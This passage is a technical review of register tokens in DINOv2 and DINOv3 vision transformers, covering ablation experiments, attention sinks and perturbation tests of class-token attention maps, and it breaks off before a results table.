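Accuracy rose by about 1 to 4 percentage points on the harder datasets and fell by less than 1 point on ImageNet. The new input also made it easier to reject images that belong to none of the ImageNet categories. With a threshold that accepted 95% of images from those categories, the ViT-L classifier wrongly accepted 32.2% of the other images on average over six datasets, down from 36.8%.

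These gains may not all come from the registers, because each comparison adds the register average and also drops the patch average. Part of the gain could come from dropping the patches, which may tie the classifier to the typical backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Comparing against a classifier on the class token alone would show how much the registers add. Yellapragada and colleagues also report that registers by themselves generalize poorly to the harder datasets.

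Both the probes and these classifiers take the registers directly as input, so they show that a new classifier can use the content of registers, but they don't test whether the model's own later layers use it.

### Holding every register at its average

Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four DINOv2 models with registers. They averaged each register's state over 10,000 ImageNet training images, then overwrote all four registers with these averages at the output of every layer and measured ImageNet accuracy.

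| DINOv2 with registers | Original registers | Registers fixed at their averages |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G | 87.0% | 87.0% |

No model lost more than 0.2 pp, which is about the sampling error with 50,000 validation images. Overwriting the registers after every layer also prevents them from carrying information about the image from one layer to the next. If the class token normally collected important information from the registers, it must have been able to get that information elsewhere.

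With the registers fixed, each one has the same key and value for every image. Together they act like the attention bias that Marouani and colleagues trained into DINOv2, but with four key-value pairs per head instead of one. The word "bias" is slightly misleading, because how much of each fixed value a token takes still depends on its query, and therefore on the image. When a token attends more to the registers, it takes less from the other tokens. Fixed registers can still affect how the model processes an image, but the information that controls their effect comes from the other tokens.

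The probes can decode an image's category from its registers, so the registers must vary with the image. Sun and colleagues describe registers as having learned values that are independent of the input image, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that ImageNet classification doesn't need this variation.

### Mean, noise and shuffled registers

Parodi and colleagues ran a very similar mean test in 2026, although they don't cite the earlier one. They extended it to DINOv3, to two dense tasks and to two more replacements, matched noise and shuffling. They tested the small (21 million parameters) and base (86 million) versions of DINOv2 with registers and of DINOv3.

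They overwrote the states after every layer, as in their class-token experiments, using functions called hooks that leave the model's weights unchanged. The dense tasks were again segmentation and correspondence between views. They trained the classification probe on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000 others. This small training set probably explains much of why their accuracies are lower than those Sun and colleagues report.

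The table gives the results for the small models. DINOv2 here is the version with registers. Patch similarity is the average cosine similarity between a patch token's final states with and without the intervention.

| Model | Registers | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 67.3% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 | Zero | 48.4% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 0.605 |
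| DINOv2 | Mean | 67.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 0.959 |
| DINOv2 | Matched noise | 67.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 0.955 |
| DINOv2 | Shuffled | 67.8% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | Original | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| DINOv3 | Zero | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
| DINOv3 | Mean | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| DINOv3 | Matched noise | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| DINOv3 | Shuffled | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

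Zeroing lowered classification accuracy by 18.9 pp in DINOv2 and 36.6 pp in DINOv3. No other replacement lowered any score by more than 0.6 pp. The slight gain from shuffling in DINOv2 is about the size of the sampling error, roughly 0.5 pp for 10,000 test images.

The base models gave the same result. Zeroing reduced DINOv2's classification accuracy from 74.5% to 55.2% and its segmentation score from 72.3% to 64.1%. It reduced DINOv3's classification accuracy from 73.3% to 36.8% and its segmentation score from 83.4% to 59.6%. The largest loss from any other replacement was 0.8 pp, on DINOv2's correspondence score.

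The attention patterns fit this result. In the last layer of the small DINOv2 model, averaging the registers gave a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.005, compared with 0.144 for zeroing them.

Patch similarity shows whether the replacements changed anything inside the model, since a replacement that changed nothing would trivially preserve performance. In DINOv2, a similarity of 0.952 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between the old and new patch states, so the shuffled registers did alter the patches without harming task performance. In DINOv3, a similarity of 0.998 corresponds to less than 4 degrees. Parodi and colleagues count both as genuine changes, but a more natural conclusion for DINOv3 is that the registers' image-specific content barely reaches the patch tokens. Zeroing rotated the patch states by more than 50 degrees in both models.

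They also checked whether any four zero vectors would do as much damage by zeroing four randomly chosen patches instead of the registers. Parodi and colleagues report these changes in classification accuracy:

| Model | Four random patches zeroed | Four registers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-S | −1.0 pp | −18.9 pp |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | −0.5 pp | −36.6 pp |
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-B | 0.0 pp | −19.3 pp |
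| DINOv3, ViT-B | −2.3 pp | −36.5 pp |

The zero vector is therefore harmful mainly at the registers' positions. But registers receive far more attention than ordinary patches, so zeroing them disturbs the other tokens more. A fairer control would be to zero patches that normally receive as much attention as the registers, but models with registers have few or no such patches.

Shuffling is the strictest of these replacements because it inserts information from the wrong image. If the class token normally took the category from the registers, shuffled registers should cause wrong predictions. But each layer used a different shuffle, so the false signals could partly cancel out. A stricter test would take the registers from the same donor image at every layer and count how often the model predicted the donor's category.

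### A conflicting ablation

One experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced registers with averages at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model. Replacing one register hardly changed the model's representation, lowering cosine similarity by about 0.01, but replacing two lowered it by about 0.50. They concluded that the registers share a function and that the model can do without only one of them.

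This is hard to reconcile with the patch similarity of 0.959 that Parodi and colleagues measured after replacing all four registers with averages, at every layer, in what appears to be the same model. The choice of replacement vector could explain the difference. Parodi and colleagues used a separate average for each register at each layer, which keeps the register's key close to its usual value. An average taken over several registers, or over other tokens, could be as far from the network's usual inputs as the zero vector. Varma and colleagues don't specify which average they used. They also measured only similarity and attention maps, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model would have lost.

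If the replacement is harsh, it is plausible that accuracy drops suddenly once several registers are replaced. When Parodi and colleagues zeroed the registers of the base DINOv3 model one at a time, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.7 pp per register, and the four losses sum to 5.2 pp. Zeroing all four together lowered accuracy by 36.5 pp. Perhaps attention heads can shift their attention to the remaining registers as long as at least one still works normally. Registers would then be partly interchangeable, which fits the idea that they act as a bias better than the idea that they store separate information.

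Varma and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They set the five most active features of a register to zero and inserted the rebuilt state into the model. Cosine similarity fell by 48.17%. Similar changes to artifact tokens in the DINOv2 model without registers lowered it by only 0.31%. They take the difference as evidence that registers matter much more than artifact tokens, and describe register features as closer to high-level concepts.

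However, removing a register's five least active features had almost the same effect, a fall of 47.05%. If it hardly matters which features are removed, their meaning can't explain the damage. The rebuilt state itself may be the cause, because autoencoders trained only on registers or artifacts produced states with a similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Inserting the rebuilt state with no features removed would test this.

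Varma and colleagues offer a different explanation, that registers perform a general stabilizing function. They infer this because, after a strong enough disruption, the same five features became the most active regardless of the image. Sun and colleagues agree that registers have this function, but the two groups disagree about how easily an average can take it over.

### A task where register content matters

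Classification, segmentation and matching may not need the information that registers hold. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, tested a task more likely to need it. They froze the base versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 and trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the original image from their output tokens. Such decoders usually receive only the patch tokens. Adding the four registers reduced pixel error on ImageNet by 3.3% for DINOv2 and 3.0% for DINOv3.

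They then kept one trained DINOv2 decoder and each image's patches fixed and changed only the registers. The table gives the average DISTS score over 50,000 ImageNet images. DISTS measures how much the decoder's output differs from the original image in structure and texture, so lower is better.

| Registers given to the decoder | DISTS |
|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.1044 |
| Predicted from the image's patches | 0.1121 |
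| Average over the training set | 0.1289 |
| Predictions for another image | 0.1333 |

Mean and shuffled registers clearly made reconstruction worse, although they were harmless in the classification and dense-task experiments. Shuffled registers, which carry false information about the image, did slightly more harm than mean registers, which carry no image-specific information, as one would expect if the content matters.

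Much of the image-specific content in the registers concerns colour. Drexlin and colleagues trained linear models to predict an image's average colour from all of its DINOv2 patch tokens. Adding the image's registers raised the share of variance explained from 0.573 to 0.663, while adding shuffled registers did not produce this gain. The image's own registers did not improve predictions of finer spatial detail. In another test, they altered an image's colour and saturation, then gave the decoder the altered image's registers with the original patches. The average colour of the reconstruction shifted about half as far as that of the altered image. The similarity between a classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the original image fell only from 0.929 to 0.924.

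This may explain why ImageNet accuracy survives the loss of register content, since an overall colour cast or a change in lighting seldom turns one category into another. But the category can also be decoded from registers, and classification doesn't seem to need that part of their content either.

The reconstruction results don't show that DINOv2 itself uses what its registers hold. Drexlin and colleagues changed the registers after the encoder had finished, so only the decoder could respond. To test the encoder, one could fix its registers at their averages in every layer and train a decoder on the patch tokens alone. If colour and lighting became harder to reconstruct, that would show that the patches normally get some of that information from the registers.

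The scores also overstate how much information only the registers can supply. The decoder had been trained with correct registers, and replacing them with averages raised DISTS by 0.0245. In a separate comparison on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, training a decoder without registers raised DISTS by only 0.007 relative to a decoder with them. Registers predicted from the patches also recovered about two-thirds of the difference between average registers and the image's own, so the patches must contain much of the same information.

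Drexlin and colleagues suggest that registers improve classification by absorbing background and appearance, which leaves the class and patch tokens with purer information about the category. This could only be an effect of training, because attention copies content between tokens, and a register that takes in the colour of the sky doesn't remove it from the patches. When Sun and colleagues emptied the registers of image content in every layer, the class token remained just as useful. Registers may still influence what the other tokens learn to represent, but comparing models trained with and without them can't separate this from the benefit of having a constant to attend to.

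### Backup routes and fine-tuning

The replacement experiments show that register content is unnecessary when the rest of the model works normally. The class token can still attend directly to the patches, which contain much of the same information. Registers may therefore be a second source that the intact model doesn't need. An experimenter could test this by blocking the class token from attending to the patches in the late layers, then comparing accuracy with the image's own registers and with shuffled ones. Higher accuracy with the image's own registers would show that the later layers can use their content when the class token can't attend to the patches.

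The mean test has been run on the giant DINOv2 model for ImageNet classification, but the tests on dense tasks only used models of up to 86 million parameters. Parodi and colleagues measured the effect of zeroing registers on image retrieval and on SPair-71k, where matching accuracy fell by 9.5 pp in the small DINOv2 model and 18.8 pp in the small DINOv3 model. They did not report results for the milder replacements on these tasks. Averages taken from ImageNet may also suit photographs better than sketches or medical images. Repeating the mean test on ImageNet-Sketch would show whether fixed registers are still adequate when the style of the input changes.

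All of these models had frozen weights. Fine-tuning could lead later layers to use information that they don't use now, especially for tasks that depend on lighting, blur or style. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model, one with normal registers and one with registers fixed at their averages in every layer during training and testing. If the copy with normal registers did better, the image-specific content would have helped the model adapt, even if the frozen model did not use it. Parodi and colleagues leave adaptation from a few examples as an open question, and no experiment of this kind appears to have been published by early October 2026.

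The closest existing work adds new registers instead of testing those already in the model. *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) added registers to a DINO-pretrained ViT that had none, trained the model on one kind of image, and tested it on very different kinds with only a few labelled examples. Random registers transferred better than learned ones, apparently because the learned ones had adapted too closely to the training images. Learned register content can therefore be a disadvantage when the input changes, but DINOv2's registers formed during pre-training on a much broader collection of images and may behave differently.

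Other designs depend on the content of their registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model for image sequences that adds registers to every frame, uses them to exchange global information between frames and keeps them for later tasks. In *Putting Registers to Work* (2026), each task has its own register, whose query helps select the patches the model keeps processing. Replacing the first model's registers with averages would remove information about the other frames, and averaging the second model's registers over tasks would remove what distinguishes the tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 therefore probably tolerate constant registers because of how they were trained and tested, and other models with registers may not.

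## Does strong attention to registers mean that the class token depends on them?

Registers receive a much larger share of the class token's attention than their share of the tokens, and in the largest DINOv2 model they receive most of its attention in the last layer. Lappe and Giese found that registers also dominate that layer's attention output. Yet the same model classifies ImageNet images just as accurately when every register is set to a constant average. Both results could be true if the registers contribute varying amounts of a nearly fixed vector, which can dominate the attention output without helping to identify the image. The class token may therefore depend on having registers to attend to, but not on the information they hold about the image.

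### How much attention registers receive

Parodi and colleagues measured how the class token divides its attention in the last layer. The four registers together received 17.9% in the small DINOv2 model with registers and 29.1% in the small DINOv3 model. If the class token spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the registers would receive 1.5% and 2.0%. The table compares the measured shares with the changes in classification accuracy after overwriting the registers.

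| Model | Attention to registers | Registers set to zero | Registers set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-S | 17.9% | −18.9 pp | −0.3 pp |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 29.1% | −36.6 pp | +0.1 pp |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 25.6% | −19.3 pp | 0.0 pp |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 30.6% | −36.5 pp | +0.1 pp |

At both sizes, DINOv3 gives its registers more attention than DINOv2 does and loses more accuracy when they are zeroed. Parodi and colleagues point out this parallel, but it doesn't hold within DINOv2. The base model gives registers 7.7 percentage points more attention than the small one, yet zeroing them lowers its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points more. Replacing registers with averages instead of zeros hardly changes accuracy, however much attention they receive.

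Attention is an even poorer guide to the importance of individual registers. In the base DINOv2 model, one register receives 23.5% of the class token's attention, but zeroing any single register lowers accuracy by at most 1.1 pp. In the base DINOv3 model, zeroing the register with the largest share (15.4%) lowers accuracy by 1.1 pp, while zeroing one with a smaller share lowers it by 1.7 pp.

The shares are also averages over attention heads, which can differ greatly. A small ViT has six heads, and if two of them put 87% of their attention on registers while the other four put none there, the average would be 29%. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of specialization in a DINOv2 ViT-L. Some heads concentrated their attention on a single token for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did.

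Lappe and Giese compared four sizes of DINOv2 with registers on photographs from MS COCO. In the last layer, the class token attended mainly to patches in the small and base models, but attended more to registers in the large and giant models. In the giant model, it attended mainly to patches for some images and gave them almost no attention for others. Sun and colleagues found that most of the giant model's last-layer attention goes to a single register, which is also the only token with massive activations.

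Darcet and colleagues averaged the registers' own attention maps over many images and found that they cover large areas, like the class token's map and unlike a patch's. They took this as a sign that registers carry global information. But the maps show only where registers collect information, not whether the class token uses it.

### Restricting the last layer to patches or registers

Lappe and Giese recognized that registers could receive a large share of attention without having much influence. The registers might repeat what the patches already supply, or their value vectors might be too short to contribute much. Lappe and Giese therefore changed what the class token could attend to in the last layer to test the patch integration assumption, the idea that the global representation is a weighted average of local patch features.

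They let the model run normally up to that layer. They then calculated the class token's attention output twice, once with all its attention weights on registers set to zero and once with all its weights on patches set to zero. If each row of $X$ holds the normal attention output for one image, the two restricted outputs $X_p$ (patches only) and $X_r$ (registers only) add up to it:

$$X = X_p + X_r$$

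This sum leaves out the skip connection, which Lappe and Giese studied separately.

They again used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how the outputs arrange the images.

In the small and base models, the similarities between images computed from the patch-only output matched those from the normal output almost perfectly. This match deteriorated with model size, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the normal output better than the patch-only output did. The pattern was the same for ImageNet and COCO images.

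In a second test, Lappe and Giese measured category information by training a classifier on the normal output for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then tested it on the restricted outputs for another image from each category, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the classifier's top five guesses. The classifier performed poorly on the patch-only output of the large and giant models.

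Lappe and Giese illustrate the problem with one photograph. The giant model with registers produces a clean attention map for it, without the bright spots that appear in the model without registers. But the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the full attention output is −0.0092, so the two vectors are almost perpendicular. Not every image gives such an extreme result. They conclude that clean maps from large models with registers don't show how the global representation forms, because the maps cover only the patches and most of the attention output comes from elsewhere.

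This conclusion follows from a decomposition of $XX^\top$, which holds the similarity of every pair of images:

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

A map over the patches can describe only how $X_p$ forms. In the giant model, the similarities in $X_pX_p^\top$ differ greatly from those in $XX^\top$, so the map explains little about why the last attention layer treats two images as similar.

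### How fixed registers could dominate the output

When Sun and colleagues replaced the giant model's registers with their averages in every layer, its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. They also tested masked autoencoders fine-tuned on averaged patch tokens, where the class token no longer supplies the output and so works as a register. Fixing it at its average left accuracy unchanged in all three sizes they tested. If most of the giant model's last attention output comes from registers, it seems strange that their image-specific content matters so little.

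Lappe and Giese argue that the registers vary more between images than their cosine similarity suggests. In the giant model's second-to-last layer, the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few extreme coordinates dominate this figure. The layer normalization before attention scales those coordinates down, so the others can carry information about the image into the keys and values. Image-specific content could therefore reach the class token, though this does not show that the class token depends on it.

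No published experiment seems to have reconciled the two results, but the formulas suggest several ways in which both could hold.

The cosine of −0.0092 is weak evidence by itself, because a constant vector could produce it. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the patch contribution and $\mathbf{r}$ the register contribution for one image, the cosine between the patch part and the full output is

$$\cos(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2 + \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}\|}$$

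The cosine similarity between the full output and its patch part $\mathbf{p}$ is zero when $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r} = -\|\mathbf{p}\|^2$. If the register part $\mathbf{r}$ is five times as long as $\mathbf{p}$, this happens when the cosine between $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ is only −0.2. A long register vector that points slightly away from the patch part can therefore make the full output perpendicular to the patch part, even if the register vector is the same for every image and all the information that distinguishes images comes from the patches.

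Adding the same vector to every row of $X_p$ would not change CKA, because CKA subtracts the average output. The low score for the giant model therefore shows that the register contribution varies between images, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that registers act as biases.

But the contribution can vary even if the registers hold no information about the image. With every register's value fixed at $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j$, the register part for image $x$ is

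$$\mathbf{r}(x) = \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j(x)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j$$

The weights $a_j(x)$ still vary between images, so the wide variation in attention shares that Lappe and Giese observed in the giant model would make the register contribution vary widely too.

A simplified example shows how strongly this can affect CKA. Suppose there are 100 images and one register, whose value vector always has length 10. The class token gives the register 0.2 of its attention for half of the images and 0.8 for the other half. Each image's patch contribution has length 1 and is perpendicular to the register's value and to every other image's patch contribution. CKA with the full output is then only about 0.11 for the patch part, but almost exactly 1 for the register part. Yet the patch part alone can distinguish all 100 images, while the register part only separates them into two groups.

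The classifier test has a different weakness, since its accuracy could fall even if the patch-only output still contained the category information. A linear classifier gives category $k$ a score of $\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{o} + b_k$, where $\mathbf{o}$ is the attention output. Removing a constant register contribution $\mathbf{r}$ changes that score by $-\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which differs between categories but is the same for every image. The classifier could then favour the same few categories for all images. Training a new classifier on the patch-only output would show whether the category information was missing or the old classifier could no longer use it.

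Registers could also supply image-specific information that affects how similar two images appear to the model more than how it categorizes them. Drexlin and colleagues found that a decoder given only the four registers recovered some of an image's colour and texture but lost most of its objects and layout. If the class token takes in such information, removing that information could change which photographs seem alike without changing what the model recognizes in them. The decoder experiment used registers taken after the last layer of a much smaller model, so it is unclear whether the result applies to the giant model's class token.

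The two experiments also cover different parts of the computation. Lappe and Giese compared only what attention adds in the last layer, while Sun and colleagues measured accuracy after the skip connection had added what the class token already held. In the giant model without registers, the class token is already close to its final state before the last layer's attention output is added. If the model with registers behaves similarly, even a large change to that output might leave most predictions unchanged.

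Other routes may also compensate, since the class token can still attend to the patches and the ImageNet classifier may have received the average patch token as well.

Repeating the alignment test with mean-ablated registers would separate these explanations. In the last layer of the giant model, an experimenter would keep each image's attention weights but replace the registers' value vectors with their averages:

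$$\mathbf{o}'(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i(x)\,\mathbf{v}_i(x) + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j(x)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j$$

If CKA between $\mathbf{o}'$ and the normal output is close to 1, the registers contribute varying amounts of fixed vectors. If CKA stays low, their values carry image-specific content that shapes the output. Repeating the test with registers fixed in every layer would show whether the similarities between images' final class tokens stay the same. If they changed, the unchanged ImageNet accuracy would mean only that the model doesn't need this content to tell categories apart.

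The outcome would also affect how to read a clean attention map. If the registers contribute only varying amounts of fixed vectors, the map still shows the weights for all the patch content that the class token receives in the last layer. If they contribute image-specific content, the map leaves out a source that may hold information from anywhere in the image.

### Attention that brings back little

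An attention sink is a token that draws disproportionate attention from many others. Heavy attention can have little effect, as in BERT, a language model whose input contains a separator token, [SEP], at the end of each text segment. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. To test whether this matters, it measures how much the training loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention would barely affect the loss.

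The measure is closely related to the size of the value vector. With the other weights held fixed, the response of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to the weight on token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{o}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$$

so a value vector close to zero gives a response close to zero, however high the weight. A 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes earlier evidence of this in both BERT and vision transformers, where [SEP] and background patches received heavy attention but had value outputs near zero. In BERT, heads with a specific function attended to [SEP] when that function didn't apply to the current word. *What Does BERT Look At?* therefore suggests that attention to [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing.

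A head needs such a place because its attention weights must sum to one. If a sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of a token's attention and the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, then Fesser and colleagues show that the sink's value must satisfy

$$\|\mathbf{v}_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. For example, if the sink receives 0.9 of the attention, the longest value has length 1 and the output has length 0.05, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.17.

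Fesser and colleagues distinguish these no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, which have values of ordinary length and add multiples of the same vector to many tokens. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most register sinks had very short values, as no-op sinks do, but a smaller group acted as broadcast sinks. In the giant model without registers, no-op sinks were mainly in early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in deeper ones. If the model with registers follows the same pattern, its last layer could well contain the long, nearly fixed vectors that would explain the results of Lappe and Giese.

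Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks in pretrained vision transformers and measured how the final patch tokens responded:

| Change | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Value replaced with the head's average sink value, or one from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Value replaced with an ordinary one | Larger effect | Large effect |
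| Attention to the sink removed | Larger effect | Large effect |

The results for no-op sinks show that a model can depend on attention to a token without using anything the token contributes. Zeroing the token's value changes little because it is already close to zero. Removing the attention disrupts the model more because the head then writes the values of ordinary tokens. Broadcast sinks do contribute something, but Fesser and colleagues found that this contribution was largely the same across images in the heads they tested. Their experiment measured patch tokens, so it supports this account of the class token only indirectly.

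The small gradients in BERT are consistent with the harm from removing attention, because they measure the effect of slightly changing one weight with the others fixed, whereas blocking a sink shifts all its weight to other tokens. When Varma and colleagues replaced two registers with averages in the small DINOv2 model, signals resembling high-norm artifacts reappeared in the attention maps. Patches may have become sinks instead, but the intervention was unusually severe, so the result is hard to interpret.

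A token's share of attention is, by itself, a poor guide to how much it contributes to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines image tokens that act as attention sinks in several models that answer questions about images. In one group of models, these tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the vector's direction, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.98. In some layers of another model, Gemma-4, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the direction much more, with cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.67.

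Even a short value vector may affect a head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that sink values in language models point slightly against the values of other tokens, so the sink subtracts something those tokens share. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also concludes that sinks suppress information, and finds that a head's output is shortest when the sink receives much less than all of the attention. This is consistent with partial cancellation, because a sink can cancel the other tokens' values only if those tokens still have some weight. The same slight opposition, combined with a longer register vector, could produce the near-zero cosine in the giant DINOv2 model.

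### Does the dependence begin only in the last layers?

Parodi and colleagues infer that attention to registers also develops in much earlier layers than dependence on them. In the small DINOv2 model with registers, the registers receive about 20% of the class token's attention by layer 6, counting from zero. In DINOv3, the share rises more steeply, to about 29% in layer 11, the last. But zeroing the registers reduces classification accuracy only in layers 10 and 11.

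The accuracy curves don't show when the class token starts to depend on registers, because even with normal registers, a linear probe on the class token performs near chance until layers 10 and 11. In a layer where normal accuracy is 2% and chance is 0.1%, for example, losing all information about the category could lower accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So the lack of a large drop in layer 6 isn't evidence that the class token doesn't need registers there.

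The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of each layer, because Parodi and colleagues zeroed the registers throughout the network. The class token or the patches could lose information in layer 5 that affects classification only after later layers use it. The growing disturbance to the attention patterns is consistent with this.

In DINOv3, zeroing the registers improved the probe's accuracy at intermediate layers but severely reduced it at the end of the network, which suggests that the registers already affect the class token in the middle layers. Parodi and colleagues suggest that the network comes to depend on registers only as category information consolidates. Alternatively, the registers may normally add something to the class token that makes the category harder for a linear probe to recover. The improvement needs to be repeated in more training runs before it can support either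 explanation.

Parodi and colleagues also point out that DINOv3's patch tokens vary along few directions well before the last layers. They measured this by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that account for most of the variation. At layer 6, it was 6.4 in DINOv3 and 32.3 in DINOv2 without registers. But it was even higher in DINOv2 with registers, at 41.7, so registers alone don't explain the early compression. The comparison also doesn't test whether the class token needs registers at that depth.

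A better test would overwrite the registers in only a few layers at a time, once with zeros and once with averages, and measure accuracy after the last layer, where it is normally far above chance. Blocking only the class token's attention to registers in the same layers would show how much of the effect reaches the class token directly and how much passes through the patches. Patch matching could also reveal earlier effects, because its normal accuracy peaks around layers 6 to 8, where a drop would be visible. The test needs both zeros and averages because overwriting the registers with averages in every layer causes almost no loss, so the depth at which zeroing does harm may show only where the network is most sensitive to an abnormal register.

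## Do class-token attention maps pick out the patches that matter?

On average, patches that receive much of the class token's attention matter more to the prediction than patches chosen at random. But attention weights alone rank patches less accurately than maps that also use gradients, which measure how the score for a category would respond to a small change in each weight. In a 2024 comparison of supervised ViTs, adding gradients roughly doubled the score of a last-layer attention map. These models have no registers, so the dominance of registers in some large models can't explain the gap. Some of the disagreement between attention and measured importance comes from the tests, which remove patches from images and can rank the same maps differently depending on what fills the gaps.

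### Removing patches in order of importance

A perturbation test removes patches in the order that a map gives and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls:

1. Run the model on the intact image and rank the patches by their values on the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked tenth, usually by replacing its pixels with black or an average colour, and run the model again.
3. Remove the next tenth as well, and continue in the same order until almost nothing is left.
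4. Do this for many images, plot accuracy against the share of the image removed, and take the area under the curve (AUC).

With $K$ equally spaced steps, the area is roughly the average accuracy:

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{accuracy after step } k$$

Positive perturbation removes the most important patches first, so if the map is good, accuracy collapses early and the area under the accuracy curve is small. Negative perturbation removes the least important patches first, so a good map gives a large area. Deletion and insertion are similar tests that track the probability of one category instead of accuracy. Deletion removes pixels from the image, and insertion adds them to a blank one.

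Suppose a model has to choose between "dog" and "cat" for an image of five patches. The snout adds 4 points to the lead for "dog" and the grass adds 1. The two ears provide the same evidence, so they add 3 points in total whether one or both are visible. The sky adds nothing, but the class token attends to it most. With no patches, "dog" trails by 3.5 points, so on the intact image it leads by 4.5.

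| Patch | Attention weight | Loss of lead if removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.40 | 0 |
| Left ear | 0.20 | 0 |
| Right ear | 0.18 | 0 |
| Snout | 0.12 | 4 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 1 |

The next table shows what happens when patches are removed one after another, either in order of attention or in order of the loss each causes when removed alone. The model is right as long as the correct class has a positive lead over every other class.

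| Patches removed | By attention | Lead of "dog" | By loss when removed alone | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sky | 4.5 | Snout | 0.5 |
| 2 | Left ear | 4.5 | Grass | −0.5 |
| 3 | Right ear | 1.5 | Left ear | −0.5 |
| 4 | Snout | −2.5 | Right ear | −3.5 |

In attention order, the model is right after three of the four steps, an area of 0.75. In the other order, it is right after only one, an area of 0.25. Reversing both orders gives 0.25 for attention and 1.00 for the alternative. The attention map does worse on both tests, because a good ranking should give a low area in the first and a high area in the reversed one. But removing patches one at a time can also miss patches that matter together. It ranks each ear the same as the sky, although covering both ears lowers the score by 3 points.

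### Raw attention, rollout and gradient-weighted relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf ran these tests in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), using a supervised ViT-B and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared the last layer's class-token attention with their new method and with attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema had proposed for language models earlier that year.

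Rollout traces attention back through all the layers. If $\mathbf{A}^{\ell,h}$ holds the attention weights between all pairs of tokens in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads, then

$$\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{I} + \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbf{A}^{\ell,h}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{\mathbf{A}}^{L}\,\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{1}$$

The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ represents the skip connection, and the class token's row of the product is the map. The formula has no term for the category, so the map is the same for "dog" and "cat". This is also true of raw attention.

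Chefer and colleagues kept the product but replaced the attention weights in each layer:

$$\bar{\mathbf{A}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{I} + \mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla\mathbf{A}^{\ell,h} \odot \mathbf{R}^{\ell,h}\right)^{+}$$

The matrix $\nabla\mathbf{A}$ is the gradient of the chosen category's score with respect to each attention weight. The relevance $\mathbf{R}$ comes from a backward pass called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a value of 1 at the chosen category and divides it, layer by layer, among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The plus sign means that negative products are set to zero, so only weights that support the category count.

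The table gives the areas for the predicted category. The last column gives the share of pixels that each thresholded map correctly assigned to object or background on 4,276 ImageNet images with outlines.

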